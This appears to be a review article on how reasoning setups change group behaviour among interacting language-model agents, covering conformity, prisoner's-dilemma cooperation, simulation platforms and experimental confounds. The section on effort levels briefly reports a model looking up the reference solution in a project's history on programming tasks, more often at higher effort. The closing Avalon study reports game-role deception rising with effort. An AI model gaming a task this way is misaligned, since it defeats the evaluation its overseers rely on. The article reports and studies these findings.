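# Social dynamics among interacting language-model agents under different reasoning setups

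## What a population of language-model agents is, and why its reasoning setup matters

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of human writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Researchers build an agent on the model by giving it a role, a memory and a set of actions, and by calling the model whenever the experiment requires a response. The role can be a single sentence, the memory a list of past rounds, and the actions two letters to choose between. The agents that interact in one experiment form a population, whether they use one model or several. A run is one complete simulation, from the first call to the last.

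Researchers who study social dynamics in these populations ask whether the agents cooperate, agree, split into camps or adopt one another's mistakes. Much recent work focuses on one factor in this group behavior, which is how each agent deliberates before it acts.

In a population of language-model agents, one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input, so the group can behave in ways that questioning each agent separately would not reveal. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a minimal experiment by Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia. Fifty agents each start with one of two random letters. At each step, the program shows one agent a list of all the others with their current letters and has it choose again, until each agent has had about ten turns. The agents receive no instruction to agree.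 Groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus nevertheless ended on a single letter every time, while groups running on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo never did and stayed close to an even split.

When a researcher polls a thousand simulated respondents separately, their individual errors may partly cancel. In an interacting system, each agent responds to what other agents generate, so errors can compound instead, as *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) points out. Fifty agents who agree because they copied each other also amount to only one observation of a group, so statistics about groups count runs rather than agents.

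### How an agent arrives at its action

The reasoning setup is everything that determines how an agent deliberates before it acts. In an answer-only setup, the model must give its action immediately. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so an action that comes first cannot draw on written intermediate steps. The network still does some computation before it produces the action.

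Chain-of-thought prompting uses the prompt to get a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by including a few worked examples with their steps written out. With eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a large Google model, achieved the best result at the time on a standard set of mathematical word problems. Other researchers got a similar effect with just the phrase "Let's think step by step". Both methods change only the prompt, not the model, and the steps become part of the text from which the model produces its answer.

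Native reasoning is a deliberation mode that a provider has trained into the model. It became a product in September 2024 with o1, which OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced as a model that writes a long internal chain of thought before it responds. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, that is, training by reward, but gave little detail. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a fuller recipe four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, usually a mathematics or programming problem with a checkable answer, the model produced 16 attempts, each consisting of a stretch of reasoning and a final answer. A simple program then rewarded correct answers and the required layout. It ignored what the reasoning contained. The training algorithm turned each attempt's reward r into a score relative to the other attempts:

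A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and count only the reward for correctness, 1 or 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more probable and that of the low-scoring ones less so. Over some ten thousand such steps the model's accuracy on a competition for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and they came to include checks and changes of approach that nobody had demonstrated to it. (These figures belong to a first version, R1-Zero. For the released R1, DeepSeek added further stages, some of which rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.)

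This history makes native reasoning interesting to people who study groups. The reward for correctness depends on one model's answer to one question, and no other party's gains or losses affect it. Experiments are needed to find out whether habits learned this way carry over when a model must choose between cooperating and defecting.

Experimenters usually control native reasoning through a setting. OpenAI offers effort levels that range from "none" to "max", depending on the model. However, the strongest models are losing the option to answer without reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests with effort "none", and according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, users cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. Experimenters also cannot directly read the reasoning trace, the text a model writes as it reasons. OpenAI's interface does not return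 the raw text, and Anthropic's returns at most a summary written by a different model.

### Where individual and group interest part

Many experiments in this field use a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all are better off if all cooperate. For example, when fishing crews share one stock of fish, each crew earns more by catching more, but together they can wipe out the stock. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest version, with two players and two actions. In each cell below, the first number is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

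| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

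Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. An equilibrium can be a good outcome, as when two drivers both keep to the right.

With these payoffs, switching from cooperation to defection always gains an agent 1 point and lowers its partner's payoff by 2. The average payoff in a population therefore equals 1 plus the cooperation rate, which is the share of decisions in which agents choose the action that helps the group but lowers their own payoff. A population that cooperates in 30% of its decisions earns an average of 1.3 points per agent per game. Each agent could still raise its own total by defecting more often, but this would lower the population's average.

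Other experiments use different payoffs. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a test of cooperation among language-model agents, gives each side 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one side defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both tables are prisoner's dilemmas because their payoffs follow the same order, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes as T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The sizes of the payoffs still affect how strong the temptation is. Defecting against a cooperating partner gains 1 point in the table above and 2 in *SODE*.

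Repeating the game changes the problem because a player can respond to the other's last move. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, objected that this did not show what would be rational in a single game. His objection also applies to experiments with language models, where cooperation rates from one round and from thirty rounds measure different things.

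A population has reached consensus when all its members give the same answer, as when all fifty agents in De Marzo's experiment show the same letter. An agent conforms when it abandons its own answer for the one a group of peers gives. For example, an agent has conformed if it picks the correct line when asked alone but picks the wrong one after seven others have named it. Consensus can occur without conformity, for instance when every agent works out the same sum correctly.

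A convention is a choice that a population comes to share even though another would have worked as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving on the right in the United States, and follows the philosopher David Lewis in holding that conventions can arise without anyone agreeing to them. Polarisation is the division of a population into camps whose opinions stay apart or move further apart. For example, agents discussing a tax might begin with scattered views and finish as two blocs, for and against.

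### From fixed rules to reasoning agents

Researchers simulated populations long before language models existed. In the early 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of household on a board and moved each household whenever too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. Fairly mild preferences produced sharply segregated neighbourhoods. In evolutionary versions of the prisoner's dilemma, players with fixed strategies meet repeatedly, and those with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves. These models are easy to inspect because the researcher wrote every rule, but their agents can do only what the rules allow.

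Replacing the rule with a language model removes that limit. The turning point was *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents, each with a persona and a memory, into a small town modelled on the video game The Sims. The agents started conversations, passed on news and organised group activities. Park and colleagues evaluated whether this behaviour was believable, which is a weaker requirement than matching what real townspeople would do. Later researchers built larger simulations, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the growth from that one town to societies of a million agents.

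Comparisons of reasoning setups in social games became more common once models with native reasoning were on the market. An early one, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), had models with and without native reasoning play economic games and found that the reasoning models cooperated less. Jung and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These models also differed in training, so a gap between them could have causes other than reasoning. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, switched the provider's reasoning mode on and off within the same model while five agents bargained over a regulation. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, also kept the models fixed but changed the prompt from answer-only to chain-of-thought.

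### Studying AI agents, or simulating people

Researchers run these experiments for two purposes, which are easy to confuse because the code can be identical. One is to learn how AI agents themselves behave in groups. Companies already deploy agents that deal with other agents, and researchers reported in 2026 that deployed agents had formed group norms of their own (for example, Feng, Huang and colleagues, *MoltNet*). A sensible measure for this purpose is whether the group reaches correct answers or good payoffs.

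The other purpose is to use agents as stand-ins for people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes the typical case, in which agents represent individuals and the researcher interprets the outcome at the level of the group, for example to try out a policy that would be too costly or unethical to test on the public. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) supports this use, arguing that a program trained on trillions of words of human text can be expected to do well at simulating at least how people read and write. These simulations are judged on fidelity, meaning how closely the distribution of simulated behaviour matches that of the people being simulated, so they have to include people's errors in about the right proportion.

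Andric distinguishes a solver, which finds the best move, from a sampler, which reproduces the spread of moves that people plausibly make. Training on human text pushes a model towards being a sampler, while rewarding correct answers, as in the DeepSeek recipe, pushes it towards being a solver. How much of the sampling behaviour remains after such rewards is an open question.

In the conformity experiment by Soffer and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting made models less likely to adopt a majority's wrong answer, which is useful for some purposes and a problem for others. The experiment gave 12 models questions with a single correct answer, together with the replies of seven peers who all named the same wrong one. The models gave up their own answer for the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials in the answer-only setup and in 6.7% with chain-of-thought prompting. This drop helps a company whose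 agents check each other's work, but it makes the models less realistic for a researcher who wants to simulate a jury or a committee. Soffer and colleagues cite a human baseline of 32%, from a 1990 psychology experiment, so the models already conformed too little in the answer-only setup, and reasoning widened the gap. The comparison is rough, because the models' figure averages nine tasks, some of them difficult exam questions, whereas the people in the older study faced an answer that was obviously wrong.

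More reasoning can bring models closer to both game theory and human judgement, though it sometimes improves one fit while worsening the other. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) tested how models judged the amount a player could expect to win in unfamiliar games. Chain-of-thought prompting brought non-reasoning models closer to both game theory and human judgement. But from o3 to GPT-5, two OpenAI reasoning models, the fit to game theory continued to improve while the fit to human judgement got worse.

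## How to build the population: agents, memory, contacts and scale

Giving agents life stories, a longer memory or a fixed partner can change how the group behaves, even when the model and the game stay the same. A comparison of reasoning setups therefore means little until the experimenter has settled and recorded these choices.

### Persona, goal and actions

The system prompt is the standing instruction that comes before everything else in a call. It can leave the agent anonymous or give it a persona. Anonymous agents suit research on AI agents themselves, since a persona adds an instruction to act like somebody else. Agents that stand in for people need personas, preferably based on real data. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2026 Scottish Parliament election with 60 agents for each of 73 constituencies, using personas based on census records. With each persona in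 its own constituency, the error in party vote shares was 9.05 percentage points. Shuffling the same personas across constituencies raised the error to 16.90 points.

Agents given varied personas may still come to behave alike. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, warn that a model's training may pull all agents towards the same socially acceptable responses. The spread of opinions then narrows over time, which is easy to mistake for mutual influence. Running the same agents without any contact helps to tell the two apart. If opinions still narrow, mutual influence cannot fully explain the narrowing seen when agents interact.

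Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, point out that language models have been trained on many papers about the prisoner's dilemma. Many researchers therefore present the game as a different story with the same incentives. If an agent's reasoning trace mentions the prisoner's dilemma by name, the agent has recognized the game despite the new story.

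The goal given to agents can decide the result. If an agent is told to be selfish and then defects, the experiment has mostly measured obedience. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) told each agent to maximise its own points and never asked the population to agree on anything. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to compare selfish and collective attitudes, and described each with four synonyms, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial". If results differed greatly between synonyms, that would mean the wording was determining the outcome.

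Agents' possible actions range from choosing between two letters to writing free text. Choices from a short list are easy to count, while free text allows moves that nobody foresaw but needs a person or another model to classify them. Models can favour an option for its position, even in a list of two, so Flint and colleagues shuffled the order. They also discarded replies in the wrong format and called the model again. If one reasoning setup produces many more discards than the others, its remaining replies are a selected sample, so researchers who use this method should count the discards in each condition.

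### What an agent sees and remembers

In the simplest design, the prompt lists the last few rounds. Willis and colleagues told agents how many players had cooperated but not which ones, so no agent could single out a defector. Flint and colleagues listed both players' choices, the payoffs and the running score, so that arithmetic errors would not be mistaken for strategy. Their 2025 preprint, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, includes a comprehension test on the rules, the history and the payoffs. The models mostly scored above 80%, and did worst at counting how often a player had made a given choice. Memory length can change how long cooperation lasts, so it has to stay the same across reasoning setups.

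A simulation that covers days of varied events produces more text than is useful in a prompt. *Generative Agents* introduced a solution that many later systems copied. Each of its 25 townspeople runs through the following loop:

1. The program writes whatever the agent can see into its memory stream, a time-stamped list of plain sentences.
2. When the agent needs to act, the program scores every memory for recency, importance and relevance, and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the last retrieval, to about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory forms. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up.
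3. Once the importance of recent events adds up to more than 150, the agent reflects. The model reads the latest 100 memories, proposes three questions about them, retrieves memories that bear on each question and writes down conclusions with their evidence. The conclusions go into the same stream, so later reflections can build on them.
4. The model plans the day in five to eight chunks, then splits these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes.
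5. At every time step the model receives the new observations and either continues with the plan or reacts, in which case it writes a new plan from that point on.

Without planning, an agent named Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch was a plausible action each time. Agents can also fail to retrieve memories. One agent said he had not been following the local election, although he had heard about a candidate. A researcher studying how news spreads would wrongly conclude that the news had never reached him.

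Park and colleagues tested the parts of their agent design by interviewing agents and having 100 people rank the answers for believability. The full design scored 29.9 on a rating scale like the one used for chess players. The score fell to 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 without a memory stream. Because the agents were interviewed individually, the test does not show that reflection makes group behaviour more realistic. Most retrieval-based memories still score entries by recency, importance and relevance, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026).

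Reflections and plans are also written deliberation, so an agent whose prompt includes conclusions it wrote earlier is not really answer-only, even if it must state its action immediately.

### A game master to run the world

A simulation needs a way to determine what happens when an agent acts. In a matrix game, a few lines of code look up the payoff. For open-ended actions, Vezhnevets and colleagues built Concordia, a software library with a game master like the one in tabletop role-playing games. The game master is another agent that controls everything the players do not.

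At each step the game master goes through the players in random order. For each player, it updates its record of the world, sends what that player can observe, and asks for an action. Small modules called components each supply part of the player's prompt, such as text about its identity, plan or latest observations. The player replies with a sentence such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master then works out what happens, informs any players who would notice, and checks whether the episode should end. Ordinary code tracks the quantities the experiment measures, such as money or votes, and can stop a player from spending more than it has.

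This design can handle a town election or a property dispute without a rule for every move. But the referee is itself a language model, so its rulings can vary between runs. If logged payoffs do not follow from the recorded actions, that is a reason to move the payoff rule into code. The referee also has its own reasoning setup, which should stay fixed when the players' setup changes.

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in which each agent has exactly one acting component, which gathers the other components' outputs and produces the action. A researcher can replace that component without changing memory or persona. This makes it easier to compare reasoning setups, provided the other components don't also use model calls to deliberate about what to do.

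### Contacts, turn order and channels

Random pairs suit questions about how a habit spreads, because the habit has to pass between agents over many separate meetings. Fixed pairs or groups let agents repay good or bad treatment, which random anonymous partners mostly cannot do, so a cooperation rate from one design does not carry over to the other. A network comes closest to social media, and its shape matters. He and colleagues simulated how news of the Higgs boson spread among 768 agents. With the real network of contacts, the error against the historical record was 28% lower than with a random network that had the same number of links. Two camps with no link between them will stay apart however persuadable the agents are, so a claim of polarisation needs a check that messages could pass between the camps.

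Agents can act simultaneously, in sequence or whenever they like. Sequential turns suit conversation, but later agents can react to earlier ones, and a fixed order may let the first speaker control the outcome. If results correlate with turn position, the order should be random. Simultaneous moves avoid these order effects as long as no agent sees another's choice before making its own. Running the model calls in parallel is a separate choice. Concordia's first version offered this option for speed, with a warning that it often made the simulated world inconsistent.

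The experimenter also has to decide which text is private. A reasoning trace can be discarded after the action, kept in the agent's own memory or shared with other agents, and each option makes a different experiment. If an agent mentions something nobody told it, that suggests private text has leaked. The platform *GenSim* (2024) offers a "script mode" in which a single call writes a whole interaction from a narrator's point of view. This uses fewer calls, but one model writes every part with access to all the information, so the mode is unsuitable for studying secrets, bluffing or independent judgement.

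### One model or several, and when to stop

A population that runs on a single model is easier to interpret, since differences between runs cannot come from the mix of models. However, its agents may agree only because they started with the same leanings. Asking each agent once before any contact reveals those leanings. Mixed populations are more like a market in which companies deploy different products, but they need more runs because the proportions of the mix become another variable. Flint and colleagues repeated their experiment with four single-model populations, which guards against mistaking one model's habit for a general pattern.

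A run can end after a fixed number of rounds or when the population settles. With N agents, Flint and colleagues stopped a run when at least 98% of the last 3N meetings had ended in a match, or after 1,000 population rounds of N meetings each. Under a looser rule, a lucky streak can pass for a convention. Runs that reach the limit without settling belong in the results, because leaving them out makes agreement look more common than it was.

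The game length stated in the prompt should match the length the program allows. The preprint's example prompt gives 100 rounds, although an agent could play about 2,000 times before the limit. This mismatch probably does little harm in a coordination game, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round gives agents a reason to defect as it approaches.

### Platforms for thousands or millions of agents

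Large platforms mainly add a detailed environment and ways to make fewer model calls. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, AgentSociety places more than 10,000 agents in a realistic city where they travel, work and spend money. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) imitates X and Reddit with up to a million simulated users. These agents can choose from 21 actions, including doing nothing, and their network changes as they follow and unfollow each other. Each agent has a probability of being active for each hour of the day, so most are idle at any moment.

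A recommender system decides which posts each agent sees. In the Reddit version, posts compete on a "hot score":

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) · (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, t is the posting time in seconds and t₀ is a fixed starting date. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, being 12.5 hours newer raises the score as much as having ten times the net votes. When agents seem to follow the crowd, part of the cause may be this formula, which determines which posts they see. OASIS also has agents write out their reasoning with each action and stores it in their memory, so its standard configuration is not an answer-only baseline.

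At still larger scales, the original model no longer makes most of the decisions. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reuses responses to repeated prompts and leaves routine decisions to small models trained to imitate the large one. *GenWorld* (2026), a city simulator for more than 200,000 agents, lets researchers choose between fixed rules, a full language model and a small model that imitates it. Studies that use such systems to draw conclusions about reasoning need to report how many decisions involved any reasoning.

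### Replacing the model with a table

Flint and colleagues found a much cheaper method for small games. Their agents meet in random pairs and each picks one of two words, with a reward if the words match. An agent remembers its last five meetings. Each meeting has four possible outcomes (two words for the agent, two for its partner), so the number of possible memories, including shorter ones from early in the game, is

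1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = (4⁶ − 1) / 3 = 1,365

The researchers turned each memory into a prompt and read the scores that the model assigns to the two words as the next piece of text. They converted the scores w into probabilities:

P(word i) = exp(wᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ / T)

The temperature T, set to 0.5, controls how random the choice is. At this setting, a word that scores 1 point higher than the other has a probability of about 88%. The resulting table is the stored policy. To simulate a meeting, the program looks up both agents' memories in the table, draws a word for each at the listed probabilities and updates the memories, without calling the model again.

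The following game uses the same rules, with two letters in place of the words.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Agents | 24, all on one model, without personas |
| Goal | Maximise own points, given the partner's behaviour |
| Actions | F or J, in shuffled order |
| Payoffs | +100 each for a match, −50 each otherwise |
| Memory | Last five meetings: both choices, payoffs, total score |
| Contacts | Random pairs; agents know nothing about the population |
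| Turn order | Simultaneous |
| Channels | The letter only |
| Reply | Letter first; repeat and count malformed replies |
| Stopping rule | 71 of the last 72 meetings matched, or 1,000 population rounds |
| Runs | 1,000 |

One population round has 24 meetings and takes 48 model calls. If a typical run settles after ten population rounds, it takes 480 calls, and a thousand runs take 480,000. A single run that reaches the limit takes 48,000. The stored policy takes 1,365 readings, or 2,730 with both orders of the letters, and these can be reused for any number of runs and any population size. Even with both orders, the stored policy takes fewer calls than querying the model at every meeting once the runs total 57 population rounds, or about six typical runs.

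The table grows quickly in games with longer memories or more words. It would have about 1.4 million entries with a memory of ten meetings, or about 10 billion with the original memory length and ten words instead of two. The prompt must also depend only on the remembered meetings, so it can't include the round number.

The more serious drawback for research on reasoning is that the probabilities describe the next piece of text, so the model cannot deliberate before answering. The example prompt says "Please think step by step before making a decision", but the required format puts the answer before the reason. The experiment is therefore answer-only, although its instructions suggest chain-of-thought prompting. The preprint's justification for this order is that written reasoning can introduce biases of its own.

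This particularly affects one of the four models, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team that normally deliberates at length before it answers. Flint and colleagues list it among "instruction-tuned" models, apply the same answer-first format and mention no thinking phase. Their results for "Qwen" therefore show what the model does when it cannot deliberate. The preprint checks the table against normally generated replies for Phi-4 and Llama 3.1, but not for QwQ-32B. The method also can't be used with models that no longer let users switch reasoning off.

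A table can still reflect reasoning if the researcher fills it by sampling. The model reasons in full, say 100 times for each of the 1,365 memories, and the share of F answers becomes the entry. This takes 136,500 calls, far more than reading the scores requires but fewer than the 480,000 needed for a thousand direct runs. Each entry has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

Willis and colleagues have the model do its reasoning before the game. The model describes a strategy in words and then translates it into a program, which plays in groups of up to 256 without calling the model again. The program can respond to other players only in ways the model wrote into it, so the method cannot show how an agent would reason about a situation the strategy does not cover.

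## How to vary reasoning without varying anything else

A model produces its action from the preceding text, and every reasoning setup works by changing that text. Most setups also change other things, such as output length or what the agent remembers, and any of these could cause a difference in group behaviour.

### The setups in use

| Setup | What precedes the action | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
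| Answer-only | The prompt | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | The prompt, an instruction to reason, the steps the model writes | Output length, wording of the prompt |
| Reflection | The prompt, the model's first answer, a request to reconsider | The request may hint that the first answer was wrong |
| Native reasoning | The prompt and a reasoning trace, often hidden | Output length, sometimes sampling settings and memory |
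| Structured private notes | The prompt and notes the agent keeps under fixed headings | Output length, memory |
| Predicting others | The prompt and a forecast of what the others will do | The topic of the reasoning |

A setup is still answer-only if agents give their reasons after their choice, as in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026). Switching native reasoning off doesn't guarantee an answer-only setup. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 solved 79.7% of competition mathematics problems with reasoning off and 72.3% at low effort, probably because with reasoning off it could still work through the problems in its visible replies. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes how reasoning leaks into the non-reasoning mode of models that offer both modes. The leakage adds up over long agent runs, because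 each step becomes input to the next.

For chain-of-thought prompting, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* required a list with a set number of steps, followed by a conclusion. If the model wrote the wrong number of steps, the program prompted it again. The content of the steps was left to the model, and in one five-step example the last step included "ensure self-interest", although the game prompt had not told the model to be selfish. A drop in cooperation could therefore come from a goal the model introduced in the steps, which researchers can notice only by reading a sample of them.

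The same study tested reflection by adding the model's first answer to the conversation, followed by "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This prompt also draws attention to the payoffs. Asking for a second answer without mentioning reflection or outcomes is a useful control, because it measures how often the model switches just because it was asked twice.

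Private notes give agents a memory as well as a chance to think. Before each move, Andric had agents update five fields: the concessions on each side, the state of the talks, the opponent, and the open issues. To find out which feature of the notes mattered, Andric separately tested a larger output budget without notes, notes on generic topics, free-form private thinking, and a ready-made summary that agents could read but not write. None of these had the effect of the original notes.

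Telling an agent to predict others' behavior changes what it reasons about. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) compared a basic prompt with two prompts of this kind in repeated games. In one, called social chain-of-thought, the agent predicts the other player's move before choosing its own. In the other, the agent infers the opponent's whole strategy and evaluates plans for the rest of the game. If these agents do better than answer-only agents, the cause may be the forecast rather than reasoning in general. A fair control is an equally long instruction to reason about something else in the game.

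### Two models, or one model with a switch

Many comparisons use one model that reasons and another that doesn't. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and o1 in 16. OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o, so this gap combines the effects of deliberation and training. The paper assumed that the two models share training data and algorithms, since OpenAI released them in the same year.

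Models trained differently can cooperate at very different rates. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, while its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 56.8%. Someone comparing the older model without thinking to the newer one with thinking could easily and mistakenly conclude that reasoning doubles cooperation.

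Switching reasoning on and off within one model keeps the weights the same, which removes most of this problem. But a developer may train the two modes on different examples, giving them different habits. The comparison also shows only what that model's reasoning mode does, and another provider's may behave differently.

### What an effort label means

Effort levels look like doses, but "low" at one provider has no fixed relation to "low" at another. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a guide to the evaluation software of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, lists how each provider handles the labels. Several entries would ruin an experiment that relied on the label alone:

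- The model deepseek-v4-pro currently runs requests for low effort at high effort, so a comparison of the two levels would compare a condition with itself.
- Mistral's reasoning models have only "none" and "high", and the software converts every level from minimal to max into "high".
- When a model runs through the services Groq or Ollama, the software leaves out the setting "none", and the model reasons at its default level.
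- GPT-5.6 models treat the level as a ceiling. On a prompt that seems easy they may not reason at all, even at higher levels, and a one-shot prisoner's dilemma could well be such a prompt.

Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a behavioural signal rather than a budget of tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write). The setting can also affect the visible reply and tool use. The same level produces different amounts of thinking in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so results don't carry over even between versions. These differences come partly from training. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss was trained to follow effort keywords in its system prompt, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning.

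Leaving out the effort setting is risky too. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so upgrading the model would also lower the effort. Anthropic states that leaving the setting out is exactly the same as setting the default level. However, *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5, whose default is high, cost about one cent more per call with an explicit "high" than with no setting (95% interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents). Moon used only 30 mathematics problems, and the service may have changed since. Still, it is easy to set the level explicitly and record how many reasoning tokens each call used.

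Reasoning effort can change what agents do as well as how long they think. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6-sol looked up the reference solution in the project's history in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest level Sun and colleagues tested. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 on the same tasks at low effort. If agents in a simulation decide how often to act, changing their reasoning setup could therefore also change how much they interact. Fixing the number of model calls per round prevents this.

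### Other differences that come with reasoning

Even irrelevant text can help a model, because the model does more computation before answering. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) inserted meaningless filler, such as number sequences or lists of animals, between the question and the answer. Many of the 13 models they tested became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points. The tasks were arithmetic and counting variables in code, so the results don't show how much filler would change cooperation. But if agents behave differently when they write longer replies, that alone isn't evidence that the content of their reasoning mattered.

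Reasoning counts toward the output limit. OpenAI warns that a model can reach the limit before writing any visible answer, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. A tight limit cuts the longest deliberations from the reasoning condition, so the results depend on how the program handles missing answers. Andric's program recorded an unreadable turn as opposition, which could only make agreement less likely. At the highest effort settings, some configurations broke the format so often that their results couldn't be interpreted as behaviour.

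Temperature, which controls how random the output is, is a less obvious problem. GPT-5.5 and several later models accept a temperature setting with reasoning off but reject it with reasoning on, in which case UK AISI's software drops the setting with a warning. A script that sets temperature to 0 in both conditions would therefore apply it only to the runs without reasoning, and those runs would vary less because of temperature rather than the lack of reasoning.

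Hidden traces can also act as memory. By default, GPT-5.6 models keep available reasoning from earlier turns in their context, which earlier OpenAI models didn't do. In a repeated game, a reasoning agent could build on its old plans while an answer-only agent sees only past moves. Researchers can avoid this by setting the context option to keep only the current turn's reasoning, or by starting each call afresh with a history that the program writes. Although researchers still can't read the traces, they can compare their token counts.

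The wording of a reasoning prompt can also switch on native reasoning. Many Claude models decide on each request whether to think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that adding "Please think hard before responding" encourages thinking and "Answer directly without deliberating" suppresses it. On such a model, a chain-of-thought condition mixes prompted and native reasoning unless native reasoning is off. The effort value also becomes part of the prompt, so the prompt differs slightly at each effort level.

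Finally, reasoning may help agents understand the rules. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a harmony game, in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other player does. The reasoning models cooperated in every round, while the non-reasoning models often did not. If an agent fails to cooperate even in this game, its choices in a prisoner's dilemma may reflect confusion as much as selfishness.

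### An effort comparison in the game Avalon

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) compared three levels of reasoning effort in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil, and the evil players know each other. The group votes on who goes on each mission. Good players on a mission must support it, while evil players can secretly support or sabotage it, so an evil player can gain trust by letting early missions succeed. The good side wins after three successful missions, unless the evil side then identifies Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

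All agents ran on GPT-5.1, with six games at each level.

| Effort | Average thinking time per decision | Games in which evil players let early missions succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5 seconds | 0 of 6 |
| Medium | 37.5 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| High | 107 seconds | 4 of 6 |

The evil side's accuracy in guessing Merlin also rose with reasoning effort, from 67% to 75% to 100%, but each level had only three or four guesses, so these figures are weak evidence of a trend.

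The main result is unlikely to be pure chance. If effort made no difference and the games were independent, a split as uneven as 0 of 6 at low effort and 9 of 12 at the higher levels would occur about 0.9% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain. In other five-player games at low effort, Ellawela reports that evil players used the strategy in 27 of 76, or 36%. At that rate, six games without a single case would occur about 7% of the time, so the zero probably exaggerates the contrast. (The datasets described contain only 70 such games. The figure of 76 fits if it includes the six low-effort games from the comparison itself, in which case the rate elsewhere was 39%.)

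Eighteen games are also too few to show whether deception rises with each increase in reasoning effort. The 95% interval for the deception rate is about 44% to 97% at medium effort and 30% to 90% at high effort, so either level could have the higher true rate.

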